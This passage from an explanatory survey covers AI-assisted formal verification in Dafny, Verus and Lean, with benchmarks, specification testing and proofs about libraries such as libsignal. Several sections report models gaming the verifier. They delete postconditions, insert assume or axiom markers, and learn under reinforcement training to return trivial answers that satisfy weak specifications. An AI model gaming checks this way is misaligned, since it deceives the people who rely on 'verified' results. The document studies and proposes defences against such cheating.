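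ALGOVERI holds the task, the contract and (for each model) the number of rounds constant, but not the amount of training data. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that a shared specification can be unnatural in Lean, where an expert would often define things recursively. They found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds of repair, and that fresh attempts worked about as well as repairs for the same number of generations.

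### Proofs for existing Rust systems

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real systems, which are longer than textbook algorithms. Its 849 tasks come from eight open-source Rust projects that experts had verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. Each task supplies the code and the specification, and the model writes only the proof. An average task is 947 lines long, and more than half of that is specification. Its proof is 50 lines long and consists mostly of lemmas and assertions. About 1 of those 50 lines is a loop invariant, compared with 8 of 10 in an earlier collection of small Verus programs.

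Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% of the tasks, taking an average of 7.2 minutes each. It ran in an ordinary coding agent with access to Verus, the Verus standard library and a script that checked for cheating. Its success rate is far above the 44% for Verus in the vericoding benchmark, but there the models also had to write the code, with five attempts and no tools. Memorization can't explain the result, because the model proved 83% of the 157 tasks from the Atmosphere operating system, which was not online until after the model's release.

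The scores ranged from 100% on three projects to 37% on a controller for computer clusters. Proofs about the controller often require replacing the desired invariant with a stronger one that every step preserves, and the model rarely found one.

Atmosphere's developers had also left 25 functions without complete proofs, and the model completed the proofs for 23 of them at an average cost of $8.45. For 17 of the 25, a person had already written much of the proof. The model completed 16 of these when it started from the partial proof, but only 6 when it started from scratch.

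In another file, the model repeatedly failed to prove a lemma stating that removing the first element of a non-empty list leaves a list that does not contain that element. It then found the counterexample [1, 1] and proposed requiring that the list have no duplicates. The developers confirmed this correction and four others in the same file. Such a correction changes what the theorem guarantees, so somebody has to approve it.

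### AxDafny and its four checks

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate loop for Dafny. A model called the proposer writes a complete file, and a reviewer system accepts it or returns feedback. After each round, another model call updates a set of notes with the lessons of all earlier attempts. The proposer receives these notes, the full text of its latest attempt, and the feedback on that attempt. It has up to 20 attempts.

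A file has to pass four checks:

- A script compares the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the original ones. The proposer may add clauses for its own helper methods but may not remove or alter any that it received.
- A text filter rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` and `{:extern}`, all of which make Dafny accept something without proof.
- Dafny verifies the file.
- A language model looks for subtler cheating, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true.

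The last check is necessary because a clause such as `ensures sorted(a)` can stay unchanged but become meaningless if `sorted` is redefined to always be `true`. But this check relies on a model's judgment, so it is weaker than the other three.

Breen and colleagues tested AxDafny on DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs with their invariants and assertions removed. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny restored enough of them to verify 725 programs (92.7%), compared with 68.5% for a single attempt by the same model. Most of the gain came within five attempts. DafnyPro, the strongest earlier system in their comparison, had reached 86.2% with a human-compiled library of proof hints and 76.2% without it. The improvement over earlier work is smaller than this comparison suggests, because *A benchmark for vericoding* had already reported 89.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the same 782 programs.

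Writing the program as well as the proof is much harder. Breen and colleagues tested this by translating 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications. AxDafny solved 141 (56.4%), including 75% of the easy problems but only 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 29 (11.6%) in a single attempt. AxDafny had 20 attempts, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the loop and the extra computation. It doesn't show whether the notes or the reviewer helped.

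The researchers also checked the specifications. They had a language model compare each one with the original problem, and they corrected the 14 it flagged. One had represented a set of chosen objects as a list but did not forbid duplicates. They also tried to verify programs that always return a constant or an empty result. None passed in the 234 cases where this test applied, so the specifications at least exclude the most obvious wrong answers.

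Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified easy and medium solutions to Python and ran them on the competition's tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications don't limit running time, so the proposer could choose a slow algorithm that was easy to verify. Dafny's translation to Python also slows the programs somewhat.

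### With a person in the loop

Benchmarks usually test models that work with a verifier but without human help. In Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), a person supervised Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* reports verified versions of 37 complex algorithms, many of them finished within hours to a few days. One is the Hopcroft–Tarjan test for triconnectivity, which determines whether a graph stays connected no matter which two vertices you remove. Graph algorithms were among the hardest tasks in ALGOVERI.

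The model first turns a published algorithm into pseudocode and a contract. Once a person has approved these, a tool locks the contract and every definition it uses, which blocks the trick with `sorted`. The model then writes a Python version of the program and runs it on random inputs before it attempts any proof. A quick test can show that a proposed invariant is false in some state the program reaches, before hours are spent on a proof that cannot succeed. Another test slightly alters a state from an actual run so that the invariant still holds, runs the loop body once, and checks whether the invariant holds afterward. This catches invariants that are true in every run but too weak for the proof.

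The supervisor mostly reviews contracts and redirects the model when it gets stuck, but sometimes suggests a proof technique. The 37 algorithms therefore show what a person and a model can do together, not how often the model would succeed alone.

### Training a model on the verifier's verdict

A verifier can also help to train a model, because it grades any number of attempts without human labels. Tan tried this with Dafny and a small open model, Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion parameters. For each task, the model wrote eight programs. A program earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did neither or had tampered with the specification. Training then made a program more or less likely according to its advantage over the other seven:

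```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose two of eight programs verify and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each verified program has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This is a problem for hard tasks, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce at least one success in only about 8% of its groups of eight.

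The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, but some of the programs Tan read showed no skill at verification. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model had learned to return 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

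Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark and kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful and non-trivial specifications. On these, the same kind of training peaked at a reward of 0.247, then fell back to 0.097.

Another run used a model with 30 billion parameters and allowed four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages shown between attempts. A success earned 1 point on the first attempt and a quarter of a point less on each later one. Tampering with the specification now carried a half-point penalty. The share of held-out tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

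The model mainly learned to write better first drafts, though Tan had hoped to teach it to repair its proofs. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. In more than half of the training runs that began with a failure, the model eventually submitted empty or nearly empty text. Successful repairs, like that of the `max` program, were rare.

### Hoare logic in English

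All of these systems need a formal specification, and most software has none. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) drops that requirement. A language model writes preconditions and postconditions in English and then reasons from one statement to the next, following the pattern of Hoare's rules.

The model derives each function's contract mainly from the code that calls it, because a contract based on the function's own code would inherit its bugs. If callers 1 to *n* expect the triples {P₁} F {Q₁} to {Pₙ} F {Qₙ}, the combined contract is roughly:

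```
{P₁ or ... or Pₙ}  F  {Q₁ and ... and Qₙ}
```

A function that meets this contract meets every caller's requirements, by the rule of consequence. The contract can be stricter than any caller needs because it requires every postcondition to hold in every situation.

One of the bugs was in CCC, the AI-written C compiler from de Moura's example. A function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that does not begin with one of 16 characters. The list omits "n", so the function rejects the keyword `nullptr`. A contract that a model wrote from this code repeated the mistake, stating that words beginning with any other character are not keywords. The contract from the callers required the function to recognize every reserved keyword. At the early exit, FM-Agent could establish only that the word began with an unlisted character, which does not rule out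 a keyword, so it reported a possible bug. It then wrote a four-line C program that uses `nullptr`, and the compiler failed on it.

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four AI-written systems totaling 277,000 lines of code. It found 522 new bugs in about two days, 339 of them in the compiler CCC, even though the developers of at least three of the systems had already tested them extensively. Of the CCC bugs, 111 made the compiler generate incorrect intermediate code, and 68 made compiled programs produce wrong output. In an operating system, a network command always failed if its timeout was under 10 milliseconds, because integer division rounded the number of loop passes down to zero. A simpler version of FM-Agent, which wrote contracts from the functions' own code and asked the model directly whether the code met them, found only 57 bugs in CCC.

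FM-Agent reports a bug only if a test triggers it, so a wrong inference by the model rarely causes a false alarm. But nothing catches a wrong inference that hides a bug. In a trial on small functions, the model predicted the output correctly in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If errors were independent, as in Meyer's calculation, an argument of 50 such steps would be free of errors only about half the time. FM-Agent can translate sufficiently precise conditions into formulas for a solver, but a model does the translation and also writes the contracts. So when FM-Agent finds no bug in a function, it produces no proof that others could check. Ding and colleagues state that their system does not ensure soundness and present it as a complement to formal verifiers.

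## Can a program be verified and still be wrong?

A verifier only checks that a program meets its specification, so a wrong program can pass with a valid proof if the specification is wrong. The risk is obvious when a model writes contracts in English, as in FM-Agent, but it also exists when contracts are written in logic. A specification may be vacuous, meaning that wrong programs satisfy it as easily as right ones. It may also leave out a single requirement, or the proof may depend on an unproved assumption.

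### Valid proofs that guarantee nothing

Two kinds of Hoare triple are true of every program `C`:

```
{P} C {true}          {false} C {Q}
```

Every final state satisfies `true`, so the triple on the left cannot fail. Omitting a method's postcondition has the same effect. Dafny still checks that the method terminates, stays within the bounds of its arrays and respects the preconditions of the methods it calls, but it proves nothing about the result. The triple on the right is true because no run can start in a state that satisfies `false`. An impossible precondition makes both partial and total correctness vacuous, whereas an endless loop does this only to partial correctness.

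Impossible preconditions rarely look like `false`. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave models deliberately wrong mathematics to translate into Lean. One wrong step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). A model called Kimina produced this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them satisfies the hypothesis, so the false conclusion can be proved. If `x` could be any real number, a value of about 1.46 would satisfy the hypothesis, and the theorem would be false.

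In a verified program, an impossible precondition comes to light as soon as somebody tries to use the method, because the caller has to prove it. A weak postcondition is harder to notice. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a method that should return the largest number in a list. In essence, it looks like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

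method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{ result := 0; }
```

The method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], and Dafny accepts it. The predicate `MaxCorrect` only requires the result to be non-negative, although its name suggests a full definition of the maximum. It also rejects correct answers such as −3, the maximum of [−5, −3]. A proper postcondition would require that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. The first condition alone would let a program return any element, and the second alone would let it return the maximum plus one.

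Weak contracts seem to be much more common than vacuous ones. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted with contracts written by models. Only 104 of the contracts (1.5%) had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true, but 1,672 (23.6%) gave the wrong verdict on at least one test case. One contract was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. It required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9].

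### Assumptions that nobody proved

Verifiers let users state facts without proof, because real programs depend on hardware and libraries that lie outside the verified code. A false assumption of this kind can make every triple provable. In Dafny, the attribute `{:axiom}` tells the verifier to accept a lemma as it stands:

```
lemma {:axiom} Anything()
  ensures false
```

After a call to `Anything()`, Dafny assumes the lemma's postcondition, `false`, and can prove any postcondition of the calling method. In Verus, marking a function `external_body` likewise makes the verifier assume the function's postcondition without proof. *TLA-Verus* (2026) notes that Verus still reports zero errors for a proof that relies on this marker.

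Lean's manual explains that `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The editor may show a theorem as complete even when a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` is more reliable because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. For an ordinary finished proof, the list contains at most Lean's three standard axioms.

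Many of these assumptions are made in good faith. *Assume Statements*, part of the tutorial for the Java verifier OpenJML, includes a method that searches an array for a zero and returns its position. The tutorial has not yet explained how to reason about loops, so an `assume` statement supplies the fact that the proof needs. The method then verifies, but it cannot always meet its contract because an empty array contains no zero.

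Models also use such tricks to get a proof accepted. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes the most common one that its researchers saw, which was to change the specification. Take a Verus lemma with this contract:

```
requires x < y, y < z,
ensures  x < z,
```

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that a model deleted `ensures`. In this lemma, that would turn `x < z` into a third precondition and leave nothing to prove. Smaller models cheated in ways like this more often, and training them without a filter made them cheat increasingly often.

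A program can catch most of these tricks by comparing the contracts before and after, as AxDafny does, and searching for new trust markers. The search has to cover the whole file, since one pattern in *TLA-Verus* hides `assume(false)` in a macro (a named shorthand) that the proof then calls. But these checks can't show that a postcondition is too weak. Recognizing `result >= 0` as a bad definition of the maximum requires a reader who knows what a maximum is, or a test that includes the correct answer.

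### What 99.1% verified meant

Vempaty and colleagues measured how much the proofs from one published system guaranteed. The system, by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), has a model write a Dafny program and repair it until Dafny accepts it, then translates the program into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of programming exercises, including the 164 short problems of HumanEval, with ten programs per problem. They checked each program at three levels:

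1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one `ensures` clause.
3. At least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: Dafny accepts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2, as a share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
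| Level 3, as a share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the "verified" programs had no postcondition. Most of them were still correct, since 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's standard tests, but the proofs did little to establish that.

The prompt probably explains much of this. It contains a worked example by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which the method has no postcondition. The expected results appear in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Opus followed the example. The researchers tried no other prompt or model on this system, so the numbers don't show how often Opus would write a postcondition if asked to.

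The third level also checks how a postcondition is written rather than what it means. For a function that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` is a complete postcondition, but it fails the check because it names no predicate, while one that names `MaxCorrect` passes. The 94.7% is therefore better evidence than the 1.9%, because a program with no postcondition has no proof about its result.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval. The model may write postconditions more often for harder problems, so the lower pass rate doesn't mean that postconditions do harm.

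Vempaty and colleagues also have a system of their own, VCG, in which separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof. In an early audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the third level. VCG now enforces that level, so all its verified components pass. The researchers then ran the fully verified Rust programs on tests that the system had not seen:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
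|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A weak specification could cause these failures, but so could a bug in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a mistake in the code that connects the program to the tests, a wrong test, or a program that runs out of time, as many of AxDafny's did. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so 11.48% and 14.82% are not estimates of how often the specification was wrong.

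### Testing a specification

It is possible to test the specification directly. A good one accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one, and likewise for inputs. This leaves four ways to go wrong:

| | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | admits invalid inputs | rejects valid inputs |
| Postcondition | accepts wrong outputs | rejects right outputs |

(Researchers often discuss these errors as failures of "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which.)

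A precondition that is too weak or a postcondition that is too strong gives the verifier more to prove, so a correct program may fail to verify, and someone will investigate. When Wang and colleagues deliberately altered contracts, verification usually failed if they tried to weaken a precondition (729 of 845 attempts) or strengthen a postcondition (691 of 948). A precondition that is too strong or a postcondition that is too weak makes the proof easier, so the verifier reports no error.

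Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, show how tests can find the errors. Their benchmark has 189 Lean tasks, each with a reference specification and a median of 5 positive and 12 negative tests. One task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array. Positions start at 0, so removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5]. The postcondition has three parts, and for each part there is a wrong output that violates only that part:

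| Part of the postcondition | Wrong output |
|---|---|
| The result is one element shorter | [1, 2, 4] |
| Elements before position `k` stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| Later elements move one place to the left | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

If a model omits one of the parts, its postcondition will accept the output in that row. The same applies to preconditions. The correct precondition is `k < s.size`, where `s.size` is the length of the array. `k < s.size - 1` wrongly excludes position 4, and `k < s.size + 1` wrongly admits position 5.

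Ye and colleagues first try to prove that the model's specification agrees with the reference on all inputs. If the proof attempt fails, they evaluate both specifications on the test cases. Any disagreement shows that the model's specification is wrong, but agreement on every test only makes it likely to be right.

Running a postcondition as a test takes some work because it is a logical formula, not a program, and may contain a phrase such as "for every position `i` in the array". For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built Post2Exe, a tool that turns Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust programs. It handles 85% of the postconditions in their benchmark of 1,006 competition problems. People reviewed the rest, including those with a "for every" over an unlimited range.

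Some of the wrong outputs for these tests come from plausible but flawed solutions written by a language model, some from code that another tool has slightly changed, and the rest from altering correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 negative tests. They exposed 60 incomplete postconditions that experts had already reviewed. One was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each result to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8].

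Vempaty and colleagues applied this benchmark's checks, which cover the precondition and postcondition as well as the code and proof, to the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed. Many programs that behaved correctly therefore had specifications that did not match the task.

Tests for specifications can miss errors, just as tests for programs can. When Wang and colleagues altered contracts, the test suites caught 391 of 394 preconditions that were too strong, but only 334 of 415 postconditions that were too weak. The reference specifications that such tests rely on can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues identified 61 of 762 references as suspicious and found probable defects in 36 of those. When they restored a missing guarantee in one reference, 10 of the 11 model-written contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to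 the corrected version.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, let the verifier run the tests. Their Dafny programs come with test methods such as this:

```
var a := new int[] [7, 3, 4, 6];
InsertionSort(a);
assert a[..] == [3, 4, 6, 7];
```

Dafny checks the assertion without running anything. As with any method call, it can use only the method's contract, so the assertion fails if the postcondition is too weak. To catch a postcondition that is too strong, the researchers add assertions that should fail. For example, if a search for a number that occurs twice may return either position, Dafny should be unable to prove that it returns the first.

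### How well do models write specifications?

Writing a specification from an English description was much harder for models than writing the code. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%, with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4% on code and 27.2% on specifications. A year earlier, the best model on VERINA, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of much simpler tasks.

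Scores are higher when a model can use tools. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) gave models 581 problems from the competition site Codeforces, along with Verus, its documentation and three sample tests per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every hidden test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Many of the tests are "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had only checked that specifications accept valid inputs and correct outputs. So for almost a fifth of the problems, its specification passed those checks but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output.

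Agarwal and colleagues also looked at problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. Of the 187 they could compare, it solved 153 (82%) in Python. It could evidently program a solution to these problems but not specify what makes a solution correct. Asking a model to review the specification caught only some of the errors. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own faulty specifications, it passed 49.

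Faria and colleagues report a far better result. For 110 fairly simple Dafny programs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced specifications equivalent to the experts' in 106 cases. But these models had the finished code as well as a description, and they could revise their work until the test assertions verified. In the other four cases, three preconditions were too weak and one postcondition was too strong.

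All these models are at least one generation old, and newer ones may do considerably better. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues described proofs as a central bottleneck because GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8% of their problems on the first attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from an earlier version of the benchmark for $1,792. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Claude worked in Lean and could check its drafts without limit, but proofs are no longer a bottleneck on problems of this kind.

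The team only had to translate the benchmark's specifications from Verus into another formal notation. A coding agent had written most of the originals, and experts had reviewed them. The team tested 658 of the 1,007 translations, reviewed the rest, partly by sampling, and found none that were wrong. A translation from English is harder to check because there is no formal original to compare it with.

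### Has the problem only moved?

Tolmach and Klaus, who see specification as the new bottleneck, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Before a prover can start, somebody has to decide whether to prove that items leave in order, that memory stays intact or that no part waits forever, and whether to assume that memory can run out. A valid proof of the wrong property is still useless. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) likewise describes the effort of writing specifications as the main constraint on formal verification.

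Keles adds that readers used to have some protection against trivial specifications. Verification took so much expert work, and mattered so much to a researcher's reputation, that people could assume the theorem was worth proving. Now that models produce proofs in bulk, Keles wants people to state which properties of the software have been verified instead of calling it "formally verified".

The reply is that a specification is shorter than the code, people can review it, and writing it exposes mistakes. The median specification in VERINA has 4 lines, against 9 for the code. The difference is smaller on the harder problems of VeriContest, at 26 lines against 33, and in the Rust systems of VeruSAGE specifications make up more than half of an average task. Review works, but not perfectly, as the 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest show. Writing a specification can also expose mistakes.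 Tolmach and Klaus themselves report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts.

Sorting is a good test of both positions because its specification is short and easy to get wrong. Here is one that forgets something:

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
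{
  for k := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] == 0
  {
    a[k] := 0;
  }
}
```

The postcondition requires the array to be in ascending order when the method finishes. The method fills the array with zeros, which are in ascending order, so it meets the specification. More realistic bugs can also pass, such as a faulty swap that copies the second element over the first and then the first over the second. This turns [2, 1] into [1, 1], which is in order but has lost the 2.

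The missing requirement is that the array still has the same elements as before:

```
ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

Here `old` refers to the array before the call, and a multiset records how often each element occurs but not the order. Using ordinary sets would also be a mistake, because a set ignores repeats, so the specification would allow [2, 1, 2] to become [1, 1, 2].

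This example supports Tolmach and Klaus because even a better prover would not reveal the missing line. It would only verify the zero-filling method faster. A model trained on the verifier's results may even learn to write such programs, as Tan's model did when it learned to return 0.

However, a reviewer can find the omission in a minute, without reading a sorting algorithm, by asking what the laziest program that satisfies the specification would be. The test by Faria and colleagues finds it automatically, because "the array is in order" is not enough to prove "the array is [3, 4, 6, 7]". Trying to verify a caller that needs every original element to be there after sorting would also reveal the omission.

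The choice of negative tests matters, though. The faulty postcondition correctly rejects all 23 wrong orders of the numbers 7, 3, 4 and 6, so a tester who made wrong outputs only by shuffling would conclude that the specification was fine. Only an output with different elements, such as [3, 4, 6, 6], exposes the mistake.

For sorting, the problem moves to the specification but becomes much smaller. People have to get two lines right instead of a whole algorithm, and the same two lines work for every sorting algorithm. The gain is less certain for Tolmach and Klaus's queue, where people may disagree about which properties matter. The gain also depends on who controls the specification. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. Deleting the multiset line, for example, would be an easy way to get a sorting program that loses elements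 through verification. It is safer to settle and test the postcondition before a model starts on the proof, and then to lock it, as Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering do.

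## What has been proved about software in use, and what must still be trusted?

In the autumn of 2026, two teams published proofs about libraries already in use. Each team needed a specification before a model could start proving anything. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem took theirs from the libraries' existing tests, while Google DeepMind had experts choose security goals for the messenger Signal. Both teams proved their theorems about compiled machine code rather than source code, so users have less to take on trust.

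### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. It relies on fuzz tests, which are small functions that accept any string of bytes and pass it to the library. One for an imaginary image library might look like this:

```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
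    image *img = decode(data, size);
    if (img) free_image(img);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzz test for an image decoder specifies that no string of bytes, however malformed, makes the decoder crash. It doesn't define the correct image, and the fuzzer checks only a sample of inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved in Rocq that they hold for every input up to 64 MB. Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

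As a triple, the theorem for one test is roughly:

```
{memory holds the compiled test and any input under 64 MB}
run the test
{it has exited without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion}
```

The list of three kinds of failure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Writing past the end of an array is one example of a memory error. An assertion is a check that a programmer put in the code.

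This approach avoids much of the work of writing specifications, since the tests already exist and nobody has to define a correct image. But the postcondition is so weak that a `decode` that ignores its input and returns nothing satisfies it. Assertions can make it much stronger. If a test compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input, then proving that the assertion never fails proves that no data is lost. The theorems also don't cover code that no test reaches, and the 239 tests amount to only about two per library.

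EconoTimes and OpenNET describe the theorem differently, and theAI-generated code might still be able to run for ever under one of the descriptions. EconoTimes describes the property as exiting normally, which would be total correctness because a program that hangs never exits. OpenNET describes it as the absence of failures, which an endless loop satisfies. The difference matters for a library that reads files from strangers, because an attacker can disable a server with a file that makes the library loop for ever. Readers would need to check the formal statement to know which description is right.

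### 180 million lines

The proofs come to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a binary (a compiled program) of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 team wrote 200,000 lines in 20 person-years, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. No human team could have attempted proofs on this scale, but the comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does everything its specification requires, and a model may well spend many lines where an expert would need one.

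The proof attempts also exposed bugs, because it is impossible to prove that a program never crashes if it sometimes does. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. They include logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A buffer overflow is a write past the end of a block of memory, and attackers can often use one to take control of a program. Where a bug made one of these tests crash, the theorem can be true only of the repaired library, so people running an older release don't benefit from it.

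In a separate experiment, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. This is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, because the RFC describes the correct output.

### Secrets in Signal

The library libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal's messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of its machine code with a team of AI agents. The theorems concern two parts of the protocol. The first is a handshake called PQXDH, in which two users agree on a shared secret. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The properties are:

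- Handshake secrecy, meaning that an attacker cannot learn the shared secret.
- Authentication, meaning that an attacker cannot pass off a message as coming from one of the users.
- Forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security, meaning that after such a theft the conversation becomes secure again once the users have exchanged fresh keys.

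In the news article *AlphaProof Code*, Schock (2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and Signal staff gave feedback on the method. An agent under human guidance wrote the specification in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so these agents could not make their job easier by weakening the theorem. The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

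Published figures for the length of the proofs differ. The web description of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million" lines, and Schock gives over six million. The paper itself gives the most precise figure, about 6.5 million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 other lines that have to be right without proof. These contain the specifications and a description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but still three times the length of seL4's C code.

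Cryptographers reason about attackers in two ways. A symbolic proof assumes that cryptography is perfect. The attacker can intercept, copy, reorder and forge messages, but can never read an encrypted message without the key, guess a key or find a flaw in the cipher. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with a realistic running time. It shows that the attacker's chance of success is negligible, provided the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

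DeepMind's agents produced both kinds of proof. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, and that a symbolic proof covers handshake secrecy against a future attacker with a quantum computer. The quantum result therefore assumes that the handshake's quantum-resistant encryption is unbreakable, and establishes that the protocol and the code use it properly. If somebody broke that encryption, the theorem would still be true but would no longer guarantee the handshake's secrecy in practice.

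As a triple, the symbolic theorem is roughly:

```
{the users' keys are secret, and the encryption is perfect}
any number of steps by the two users and the attacker
{the attacker does not know the handshake secret}
```

The attacker appears in the middle line because attacks happen while the program is running. The triple covers any number of steps, so the secret is safe at every moment, not just at the end. However, the theorem rules out a bad outcome without guaranteeing progress. A program that hung before sending its first message would reveal no secrets. The other three properties don't guarantee progress either. For instance, post-compromise security describes what happens after users exchange fresh keys but doesn't guarantee that they will.

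EconoTimes notes that the paper excludes key generation, so a flaw that made keys predictable would violate the theorem's precondition without contradicting the proof. The verified binary is a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. The theorem does not cover group conversations or the rest of the Signal app.

To test whether their specification could detect real mistakes, the researchers also reintroduced into test binaries two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the binary violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean that the prover stopped too early. Like negative tests for postconditions, the experiment also checks that the specification isn't vacuous, since both faulty binaries would have satisfied a vacuous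 one. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. The table compares a proof about source code with one about compiled code.

| Layer | What has to be right | Source-code proof | Compiled-code proof |
|---|---|---|---|
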